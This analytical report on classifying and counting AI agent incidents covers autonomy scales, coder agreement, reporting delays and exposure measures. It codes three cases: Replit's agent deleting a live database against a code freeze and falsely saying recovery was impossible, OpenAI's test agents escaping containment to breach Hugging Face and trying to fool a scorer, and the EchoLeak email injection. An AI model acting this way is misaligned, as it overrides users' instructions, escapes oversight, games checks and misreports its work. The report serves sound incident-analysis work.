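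Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by giving it tasks without help, then gradually adding help until it succeeds often enough. This might work for testing products, but the result would depend on how hard the tasks are, and nobody can run the procedure on a past incident. They don't report testing whether different raters choose the same level.

Tests of two other five-level scales had very different results. In one, reported in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), two researchers rated how much each of 20 professionals delegated to an agent during a data-analysis task. The raters had screen recordings, transcripts and the prompts, which is much more evidence than coders get from press reports, but they chose the same level for only half the sessions. They were never more than one level apart, and weighted kappa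 was 0.65.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, classified how much autonomy Microsoft developers said they would accept, using a scale based on who decides and who acts. Two researchers who recoded a sample reached a weighted kappa of 0.94. The coding rules relied on explicit signs in the text, such as a requirement for approval or a right of veto, whereas Ma and colleagues' raters had to sum up a whole session in one number. Written preferences are probably easier to code than incidents, so agreement on incidents would probably be lower than 0.94. But incident coders could use the same method and apply it only to the harmful action. They could also place unclear cases between two levels, as Choudhuri and colleagues did with about 8 percent of answers.

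Level numbers mean different things on different scales. Level 1 is the most autonomous level on Ma and colleagues' scale and the least autonomous on Feng and colleagues' scale. The same role name can also refer to either the AI or the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the "consultant" at level 3. A record that gives a level should always name the scale and its version.

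### Facts that could replace a level

Wang and colleagues want repositories to record the autonomy level and four observable facts: how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the outcome, and who was harmed. They say neither of their two repositories records any of this, which slightly overstates the gap because the AI Incident Database lists harmed parties and, for some incidents, has answers to CSET's optional autonomy question.

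| Fact | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Actions since the last human input | One call deleted the data; counting earlier steps would take the agent's logs | Unknown without Amazon's logs |
| Checkpoint | A written rule that the agent broke | Disputed |
| Reversibility | Railway later helped recover data | Service returned, reportedly after 13 hours |
| Who bore the harm | PocketOS and its car-rental customers | Users of one service in one region, though Amazon says none contacted it about the outage |

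The number of actions is the measure least likely to keep its meaning over time. One command can wipe a drive, while hundreds of others may only read files. The count also depends on how the software logs its work. If agents start writing one script to do what now takes 50 separate calls, the count will fall even if nobody supervises them more closely. A record of what a person last approved, and when, would probably stay comparable for longer.

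Whether a checkpoint existed should still be a meaningful question in 20 years, but it needs more answers than "yes" and "no". In the Kiro case, for example, Wang and colleagues describe a sign-off requirement that the agent bypassed, while Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. The answers could be "none", "written instruction only", "enforced by software" and "unknown", with a separate question about whether a person approved the harmful action.

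Coders shouldn't have to judge whether the agent ought to have asked. Three annotators in *DelegationBench* (2026) often disagreed about this across 156 scenarios. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.54 on whether the agent should act or hold back, and 0.44 when they also had to choose between three ways of holding back.

Reversibility doesn't depend on the technology either, but the assessment of it can change, so the field needs a date. PocketOS's most recent recoverable snapshot was at first three months old, according to the report in the AI Incident Database, but Railway later helped to recover data.

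Who bore the harm is probably the most durable of the four facts, and it matters more as agents deal with strangers. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user, so a record that covered only the user would miss the harm.

A database that records these facts could still calculate a numbered level using a written rule, and recalculate it if a better scale appeared, as Verizon does with its incident patterns. The approval question would also distinguish users who approved a plan from those who only read a summary, which the two bands can't do.

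Public reports rarely contain all these facts, so public databases should probably keep the two bands and fill in the other fields when possible. Companies and regulators with access to logs could require all four.

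## Telling a change in harm from a change in reporting

Counts of AI incidents have been rising steeply. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which takes the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. That may be true, but the counts can't show it, because three things multiply together to produce them:

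recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that reaches the database

The last term is the hardest to see. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues describe it as a funnel in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If each of these six stages lets through half of the incidents that reach it, only 1.6 percent end up in the database. If more press interest in AI raises the rate at one stage from 50 to 60 percent, the count rises by a fifth even though agents behave as before.

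Press coverage can be a poor guide to how often incidents happen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database's self-driving incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero in the official records, but the database's monthly count rose because the press was covering Cruise heavily.

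### A method for separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues start with a question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For agents, one might ask how many of the coding-agent sessions (the subject) with write access to a production database (the opportunity) delete data without approval (the risk event) per year (the timeframe). This fixes what to count and what to divide by before anyone looks at the data.

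The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports, is best, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then by asking experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true harm can't be lower than what they have recorded.

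The two trends together give one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Harm per use | Use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Keep monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue what seems to be working |
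| Unclassifiable | Unclear, or use is unclear | Unclear, or harm per use is unclear | Get better data |

"Mitigating" is a slightly unfortunate name, because total harm can still be growing. It also doesn't establish that a safeguard caused the improvement.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study covers chatbot conversations rather than agents. It compares how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support in 2024 and in 2025.

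The AI Incident Database had two matching records in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two records that each covered a large group of cases, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. Neither the number of records nor the number of conversations gives a usable trend.

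Mengesha and colleagues therefore combined other sources. They estimated that weekly US chatbot users rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that share to every chatbot. They used OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations of this kind to estimate that 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that.

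| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The outcome is "mitigating", with medium confidence. Harm per conversation fell by almost half, but the number of harmful conversations rose by about 1.6 million.

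This result depends more on OpenAI than is apparent from the table. The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of undesirable responses, so dividing harm by exposure leaves only that share. If the true share of users with such conversations were 0.3 percent in both years, both rows of millions would double and the 0.56 would stay the same. The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, whose results the case study extends to other companies' chatbots. Doing so became riskier over the period, as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80 to 60 percent.

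The method accounts for uncertainty by simulating many possible values for each estimate. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. The final weights were 58.6 percent for mitigating, 9.8 percent for escalating and 31.6 percent for unclassifiable.

With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82 percent of simulations and rises in about 14 percent. The method treats only the difference, about 68 percent, as classifiable, and divides it between the outcomes in proportion. The 58.6 percent is therefore not the probability that harm per conversation fell. This cautious choice stops a nearly even split from looking like a finding. But the simulation varies harm and exposure independently, although one was calculated from the other, so it exaggerates some of the uncertainty. It might still understate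 the uncertainty about whether OpenAI's tests represent other chatbots.

### When the method works less well

A second case, on self-driving vehicles, is closer to AI agents because the system takes actions. US regulators' data show 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage grew faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 incidents per million miles. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91 percent.

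That seems too confident. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, so part of the fall may come from the new rule. Comparing two periods cancels out stable biases, as Mengesha and colleagues argue, but this bias changed halfway through the second period. Someone would have to apply the new rule to the 2024 reports before comparing the rates.

Changes in harm are even harder to detect for attacks, because attackers don't publish how often they try. The researchers couldn't classify AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. The breaches Verizon recorded at these companies fell from 117 to 50, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In most cases the victim's size was unknown, and nobody could estimate the number of attempts. For agents, it would make sense to ask about accidents and attacks separately, since a developer can at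 least count the sessions in which an accident could have happened.

### An invented example with agents

Suppose coding agents delete data without permission in 100 of 1 million sessions one year, and in 300 of 5 million sessions the next. Harm has tripled and use has grown fivefold:

change in harm per use = 3 / 5 = 0.6

The rate has fallen from 100 to 60 deletions per million sessions, so the outcome is "mitigating". This would encourage an engineer comparing the two years' products, but a regulator deciding how much help to provide should still plan for three times as many victims.

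Now suppose that 100 and 300 are only the recorded deletions. If the share of deletions that gets recorded has doubled, real harm has grown by a factor of 1.5 and harm per use has fallen to 0.3 times its former level. If that share has halved, real harm has grown sixfold and harm per use has risen to 1.2 times its former level. Harm per use has risen whenever the share recorded has dropped below 60 percent of what it was. An analyst who can't measure reporting can at least publish this threshold, so that readers can judge whether such a drop is plausible.

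### What could serve as exposure

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used OpenAI's internal data to show that active users of its Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who set at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours also rose nearly tenfold. The average user in June therefore gave the agent more opportunities to do damage than the average user in January, so harm per user could rise even if harm per task fell.

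The products covered by a public user count can change over time. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports fewer than 1 million weekly Codex users in February and 5 million in early June, but its July figure of 8 million combines Codex with a new product, ChatGPT Work. Dividing the number of Codex incidents by the July figure would make Codex look safer than it was.

Sessions are a better unit of exposure, but few companies publish session counts. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects logs of agents working on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It contains 28.5 million tool calls, or about 625,000 sessions at the average of 45.6 calls per logged session. Researchers could search the same logs for harmful actions, so the incident and session counts would come from one source. But nearly 99 percent of the runs used GitHub's own Copilot agent, so the rates might not apply to other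 products.

Individual tool calls cover more products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million of them from customers' own agents. A long coding task can produce hundreds of calls and a restaurant booking only a few, so a rate per call would make agents that take many small steps look safer. Anthropic cannot reliably group its customers' calls into sessions, but it did have Claude judge each call's risk, and Claude rated 0.8 percent as irreversible. The number of irreversible actions each quarter, if developers published it, would be a much more relevant denominator for deletions than the number of users.

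Without such figures, analysts may have to use downloads. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked downloads of public tools that let agents read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. If total downloads had only doubled over that time, downloads of these tools would have grown by a factor of 4.8 (2 × 65 / 27). A denominator that lumps all tools together would miss most of this growth. But downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a downloaded tool may sit idle or run thousands of times a day.

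The estimated change in incident rates can depend heavily on the measures used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combined several measures of incidents and several of use, and found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025. Dividing the AI Incident Database's count by companies' spending on AI models gave a fall of 91 percent, while dividing OpenAI's content-moderation reports and actions by ChatGPT messages gave a fall of only 12.5 percent, though over just one year. The agreement on direction is mildly reassuring. But much of the underlying data comes from ordinary chatbots, and the combined incident measure includes banned accounts and other harms that companies prevented, so the results provide little evidence about whether agents are becoming safer.

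### How coding errors hide a trend

Even if every incident is reported, labelling mistakes can make a trend look smaller than it is. Suppose the true share of incidents in which an agent exceeded its permissions rises from 10 to 20 percent. If coders correctly identify 80 percent of these incidents and wrongly apply the label to 10 percent of the others, the measured share rises only from 17 to 24 percent.

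recorded share, first year = (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.17

recorded share, second year = (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.24

The problem has doubled, but the recorded share has risen by only 40%. In the first year, more than half of the labelled incidents don't belong in the category, because a small error rate across many ordinary incidents produces many false labels.

The smaller rise is also harder to distinguish from chance. With 100 records a year, a true rise from 10 to 20 percent would be about twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. The recorded rise from 17 to 24 percent would be only 1.2 times its standard error. Detecting the recorded rise equally well would take about 260 records a year, and few categories of agent incident have that many.

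If the error rates are known and stable, an analyst can recover the true share:

true share = (recorded share − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

This correction turns 17 and 24 percent back into 10 and 20 percent. Estimating the error rates requires a sample that experts have labelled carefully from the fullest evidence available. Kappa isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many true cases coders miss or how many false ones they add.

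Changing error rates can create a false trend. Suppose the true share of incidents in a category stays at 10 percent, but a new labelling model wrongly includes 15 percent of other incidents instead of 10. The measured share would be 21.5 percent, or 16.4 percent after applying the old correction. Readers would see a serious problem getting worse when only the software had changed. The database should therefore measure the error rates again whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

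### Late reports and the fields a trend needs

A record needs six fields for this kind of analysis: event date, discovery date, disclosure route, counting unit, system version and schema version. The database can add the entry date automatically.

Counting incidents by event date places each one in the period when the harm happened. Counting them by report date can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues sorted self-driving incidents by event date, the number rose over time, but it fell when they sorted by report date. For an incident that lasts months, such as a slow data leak, the record needs a start date and an end date.

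Comparing event dates with entry dates shows how long reports take to arrive. For self-driving incidents, the average delay was 170 days, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of only about 17, because most reports arrive fairly quickly and a few arrive very late. Incident counts for the most recent months are therefore too low. Someone who checks the database in December may credit a safety measure from October with a fall in incidents that will disappear by spring, once the late reports are added.

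One remedy is to scale up the recent counts. If a database usually receives 40 percent of a month's incidents by the end of the following month, and it has 12 so far, the estimate is 12 / 0.40 = 30. Abraham and colleagues adjust the latest six months for vehicles and the latest four for deepfakes, where the median delay since 2021 was one day. Mengesha and colleagues' software can instead leave out the latest three months. This is simpler and avoids guessing, but three months may be too short for incidents that companies find only when they search for them.

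The discovery date matters because a search can uncover many older incidents at once. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, other developers quickly found similar, previously unnoticed incidents, according to Matias and Zhang. A correction based on past delays would not have predicted this. If the new records were sorted by event date alone, the preceding months would look unusually dangerous. The discovery dates would show that many of the incidents were found together, so earlier periods might look just as bad if someone searched them as thoroughly.

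The disclosure route records whether an incident came to light through the press, a company, a lawsuit, a researcher or a mandatory report. Analysts can then follow one route over time, so they don't mistake a burst of research disclosures for a change in agents' behaviour, as could happen with the Agent Incident Registry. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* didn't code the disclosure route for its incidents involving children. Anyone using them to study a trend would have to check the sources to see whether a rise came from more harm or from something else, such as more lawsuits.

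Recording the counting unit prevents the problem in the chatbot study, where one record could stand for one person or for thousands of conversations. Each record should include its unit and, where possible, low and high estimates of how many harmful events it covers, so that analysts can chart records and events separately.

If incident reports record the system version, analysts can calculate a separate incident rate for each version. Suppose an old version of an agent deletes data in 30 of 250,000 sessions, and its replacement does so in 60 of 1 million. The new version has twice as many incidents but half the rate, at 60 per million sessions against 120. This comparison requires the version for all sessions as well as for the incidents, and *AgentLogs* lacks the model for 25.3 percent of its sessions. If those sessions mostly used one model, that model's rate would look too high because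 many of its sessions would be left out of the count.

The schema version shows which definitions and coding rules applied to each record, so an analyst can see where a schema change might have caused a break in a series. The analyst can then recode a sample of records from before or after the change under the other version and calculate a comparability ratio, as health statisticians do for causes of death. The version should change even when only the coding instructions change.

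## The same agent incidents coded field by field

Recording the schema version is useful only if the fields work on real incidents. Two incidents with detailed first-hand accounts make a good test. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database, and a year later OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. EchoLeak, the vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, is a helpful third case because it caused no known harm.

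### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

According to SaaStr, Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to stop changing code, including eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce such a freeze. The agent was also working directly on the live app's database, which SaaStr hadn't realised. When some queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands.

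The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin restored it manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr calls the answer a deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which makes ignorance at least as plausible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and a postmortem. Within three days, Replit announced separate databases for development and live use, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubts that even this mode would enforce a freeze.

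### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an OpenAI test of how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult tasks. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. An internal research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

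The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

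Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous agents but doesn't identify the model behind them. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

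In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant these observations were.

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the breach to law enforcement. OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some training and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to tests like this one. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

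### Three incidents in one table

The autonomy levels for Replit and EchoLeak come from Kumar and colleagues, and the single cause listed for Replit comes from the AI Incident Database. The other answers are judgments based on the published accounts.

| Question | Replit | Hugging Face | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | | | |
| Level | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous or fully autonomous | Assistant |
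| What had a person asked for? | No changes during the freeze | Solutions to security tasks | An answer to a question |
| What enforced the limits? | Nothing but instructions | Software, which the agents got around | Software, which the email got around |
| Did a person approve the harmful action? | No | No | No |
| **Failure locus** | | | |
| One label | AI | None yet | Injection |
| Contributing factors | Model, software, permissions, inputs, organisation | Model, software, permissions, inputs, organisation | Model, software, permissions, inputs |
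| **Adversary presence** | | | |
| What triggered the event? | A user's ordinary work | A developer's test | A researcher's email |
| Who acted? | One agent | About 700 agents | One assistant |
| Did a person intend harm? | No | No | No |
| **Blast radius** | | | |
| What could the agent reach? | The whole live database | Systems at both companies | Files and emails open to the employee |
| What did it affect? | About 2,400 records | 41 servers, four repositories and four outside accounts, among others | Nothing known |
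| Could anyone undo it? | Yes, for the data | Only partly | Not applicable |
| **Confidence** | | | |
| Did the event happen? | High | High | High, as a demonstration |
| Did the agent cause it? | High | High | High, as a demonstration |
| Which label is weakest? | Why the agent deleted the data | What the agents were trying to achieve | Which cognitive error occurred |

### Autonomy: a level or a set of facts

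Two careful coders could easily disagree about which of the registry's autonomy levels fits the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents started with assigned tasks, which points to "semi-autonomous", but some later set those tasks aside to help other agents, which points to "fully autonomous".

Coders would have less trouble with the facts of each incident, which are also more useful for prevention. Lemkin's code freeze was a written instruction with no software enforcing it, so Replit needed a lock. OpenAI already had technical barriers, so it needed stronger ones and better monitoring. Calling both cases "semi-autonomous" would hide this difference.

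The approval field should record whether a person with the authority to approve the action did so. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. If the field recorded only whether someone had approved the action, a coder might enter "yes" for this incident.

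### Failure locus: one label or several factors

In the AI Incident Database, machine-assigned labels attribute the Replit deletion (*Incident 1152*) to "AI" and place it under lack of capability or robustness. The PocketOS deletion has the same labels. Yet three of the five problems SaaStr lists in the Replit case were outside the model: the shared database, the missing documentation and the lack of a planning mode. Replit's main remedy was to separate the databases, which would limit the damage from any model that ignored an instruction.

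SaaStr also accepts some blame for assuming that the databases were separate. Someone coding the incident could therefore mark the organisation as a contributing factor and cite the admission as evidence. The model's part would be harder to rate. The agent clearly disobeyed an instruction, but nobody outside Replit can tell whether it had lost track of the freeze or decided to override it.

The evidence about Hugging Face is much richer. OpenAI tested several possible factors after the event:

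| Factor | Evidence from OpenAI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that seemed impossible | 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Medium |
| Missing safeguards | In later tests, the standard ChatGPT setup could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer | High |
| Missing monitoring | OpenAI's current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | Medium |
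| Poor escalation | Staff had seen warning signs in late May | High |
| Multi-agent training | OpenAI believes that agents carried over habits of working together from training | Low |

The first result is striking because only 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up far more often than the rest:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) = 0.47 / 0.01 = 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up. That doesn't quite show that impossibility caused the misbehaviour, because agents also spend longer on hard tasks and so have more time to misbehave. The monitoring result describes the system OpenAI had in August, which it may not have been able to switch on in July.

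All this evidence comes from the company whose agents caused the breach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Without this access, coders should probably keep their confidence ratings for training factors low.

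A single label for the Hugging Face breach would leave out most of this. "Model" would leave out the lack of monitoring, and "organisation" would leave out that the agents kept going when some recognised that they were outside their task.

### Adversary presence: trigger, actor and intent

On 16 July Hugging Face referred to an "attacker" and guessed that it was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. A coder working that day would have answered "yes" when asked whether there was an adversary. Five days later it was clear that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the answer should arguably have changed to "no".

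Neither answer works well. "Yes" groups the breach with crimes, although there was no criminal. But Hugging Face needed the same defences as it would against a human intruder, so grouping the breach with the Replit deletion under "no" also fits poorly. The breach is similarly hard to classify in the Agent Incident Registry, because it fits both the "in the wild" and "safety failure" classes.

Three separate entries avoid this problem:

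- The trigger is whatever set off the event, such as a user's request, a developer's test, a malicious email or another agent's message.
- The actor is whoever or whatever carried out the harmful action. If it was an agent, the record also names the organisation running it.
- The intent is whether any person meant to cause harm, with "unknown" as a possible answer.

In the Hugging Face incident, a developer's test was the trigger, OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in, and nobody intended harm. In the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, people triggered the attack and intended harm, but an agent carried out most of it. Analysts could find every break-in by an agent by searching on who carried it out and the type of harm, then use intent to separate crimes from accidents. If a schema has to keep its actor field for people and organisations, as VERIS mostly does, it could record the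 agent's part in a field for autonomy.

In EchoLeak, researchers acted as attackers to demonstrate a weakness. The correct code for intent is therefore "no", but readers could take that to mean the weakness matters only in accidents. A coder can prevent this misreading by recording the trigger as a simulated attack.

The intent entry should cover people only, because the agents' goals are much less certain. In July OpenAI said the agents were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents could already produce answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In August OpenAI accepted that most agents already had an answer, but still called looking up solutions a primary driver of the breach. It added that its version of the scorer didn't run the check the agents were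 worried about, so their efforts gained them nothing.

Investigators had the agents' written reasoning and still emphasised different goals. A database based on press reports is unlikely to be more reliable, so an agent's apparent goal belongs in the description, along with the source for it. Revising that goal later wouldn't change how the incident is coded for human intent.

### Blast radius: reach, effects and recovery

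What an agent could reach is often quite different from what it affected. OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets inside OpenAI, but they didn't necessarily use all of them. The number is useful to a security team, which has to assume that someone may have copied every secret, but it would be misleading as a measure of harm.

If a form had only one field for blast radius, one coder might enter "all the employee's files" for EchoLeak and another "none".

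The effects also need a separate entry for each party, as in version 4 of the CVSS severity score. In the Hugging Face breach, the parties were OpenAI, Hugging Face and the owners of the four outside accounts. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) says that the agents breached four other platforms, but OpenAI had described access to one account on each of four services, with no break-in to the services themselves.

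Recovery can be partial. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and replace its credentials, but nobody can make a copied file secret again. Some agents also put private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Coding the incident as "reversible" would therefore be accurate for the servers but not for the data.

The Replit records show why the answer about recovery needs a date. SaaStr got the data back, but a reader might think it was gone for good, because OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions "permanent data loss" and Kumar and colleagues say that the event caused real data loss. With dated answers, a coder could first record "reportedly impossible" and later add "restored by the user" without deleting the first answer.

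### Counting one fault across many agents

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the Hugging Face incident, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini. The attack could be counted as one campaign, 700 agents or 41 compromised servers. All three numbers are correct, but only the first is suitable for counting incidents, because the agents didn't fail independently. They shared discoveries and influenced each other's decisions.

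The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* treats the breach as one incident with 12 reports. The OECD's monitor has at least seven entries for it, and they differ on basic facts. The OECD entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility. *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes it to trials of a new product mode, but OpenAI describes a cybersecurity evaluation.

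Anyone counting these entries would count one incident as seven. Events that stay in the news are the most likely to get extra entries, so the error grows with press coverage.

A different problem arises when one fault causes separate accidents. Suppose a bug in a coding agent deletes files for 300 customers one year. The developer fixes it, and the next year ten unrelated bugs each affect one customer:

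| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1 | 10 |
| Harmful events | 300 | 10 |

Customers are much safer in the second year, but engineers have more problems to fix. A database can show both by keeping one parent record for each fault and attaching the separate events to it. Each event would have its own date, victims and damage, with a low and high estimate of the number of victims if nobody has counted them exactly. For the Hugging Face breach, the parent record would have one event attached, the coordinated campaign, with the number of agents as a detail.

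The AI Incident Database already does part of this with its "variants", and it groups the 53 uploads of users' images by OpenAI's agents under a single record. But it lists a deletion by Google's Gemini tool and the one by Replit's as separate, similar incidents because they involved different systems. Separating them seems right for finding faults, though someone studying accidental deletions would want to count both.

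Under a useful rule from Kumar and colleagues, the demonstration of a vulnerability and a later attack get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about realized harm. If criminals had exploited EchoLeak, the attack would therefore get a new record, and the record of the original demonstration would stay the same.

Coders can agree fairly well on whether an incident belongs in a dataset. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports a kappa of 0.85 between two researchers who independently screened 50 candidates. Deciding whether two reports describe the same event is a separate judgment, and database maintainers should test agreement on it separately.

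### Confidence: the event, the cause and the labels

Soon after Hugging Face's disclosure, a coder could be very confident that a breach had happened and fairly confident that agents had carried it out, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known whose agents they were. A single confidence rating for the whole record would have made the breach seem doubtful or the attribution seem settled.

The attribution became much stronger on 21 July, when OpenAI admitted responsibility against its own interest. Confidence in other claims still depends on who checked them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days at OpenAI and covers events up to 13 July. It supports what is known about the agents' cooperation and motives, but not OpenAI's account of what its agents did inside its own network from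 13 to 19 July.

The AI Incident Database's record handles some of this in dated editor's notes. One explains that the incident date of 11 July is an inference from Hugging Face's mention of a weekend. Another says that nobody has confirmed whether some of the agents' attempted actions succeeded. These notes help readers, but software can't filter by them. It could if each answer had a status of "confirmed", "inferred" or "disputed" beside it.

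For Replit, Masad's statement gives high confidence that the agent deleted the data but contains little about why. For EchoLeak, Microsoft's fix confirms that the weakness was real, but the paper that Kumar and colleagues cite for it has "real-world exploit" in its title. A coder who relied on that title would have recorded a possible harm as an actual one.

Filtering records by a single confidence rating can also skew the results. Among the registry's 336 records of generative agents acting, 314 have high confidence, and 70 of these involve realized harm. The remaining 22 have medium confidence:

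share with realized harm, high confidence = 70 / 314 = 22 percent

share with realized harm, medium confidence = (81 − 70) / (336 − 314) = 11 / 22 = 50 percent

Leaving out the weaker records would remove 7 percent of all records but 14 percent of the harmful cases. This may be because researchers usually publish their own demonstrations, while victims' stories often reach the public secondhand. The group is small, but the difference suggests that analysts should report results with and without the weaker records.

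### How the ten cases handled revision

Suppose a database replaces "adversary: yes or no" with the three entries proposed above. A crosswalk could turn an old "no" into "no person intended harm". It couldn't convert an old "yes", which might mean a human hacker, a person directing an agent or, as on 16 July, an agent whose owner was unknown. Editors would need the original facts to recode those records. The ten cases differ greatly in how well they preserve such facts:

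| Case | What stays available | How it deals with change |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Dated usage notes and, for runways, records of lesser events | Recoding is optional; the FAA counted incursions under both definitions |
| Medicine | Death certificates and retired MedDRA terms | Statisticians code the same deaths under both revisions |
| Cybersecurity | Detailed VERIS fields and retired ATT&CK techniques | Verizon recalculates its patterns; MITRE links old techniques to new ones |
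| Driving automation | SAE's six levels | NHTSA changes its reporting thresholds and no longer receives some crashes |
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers and linked reports | Old and new taxonomies exist side by side |
| Government forms | Reports that meet the legal definition | New York adopted California's definition before its own law took effect |
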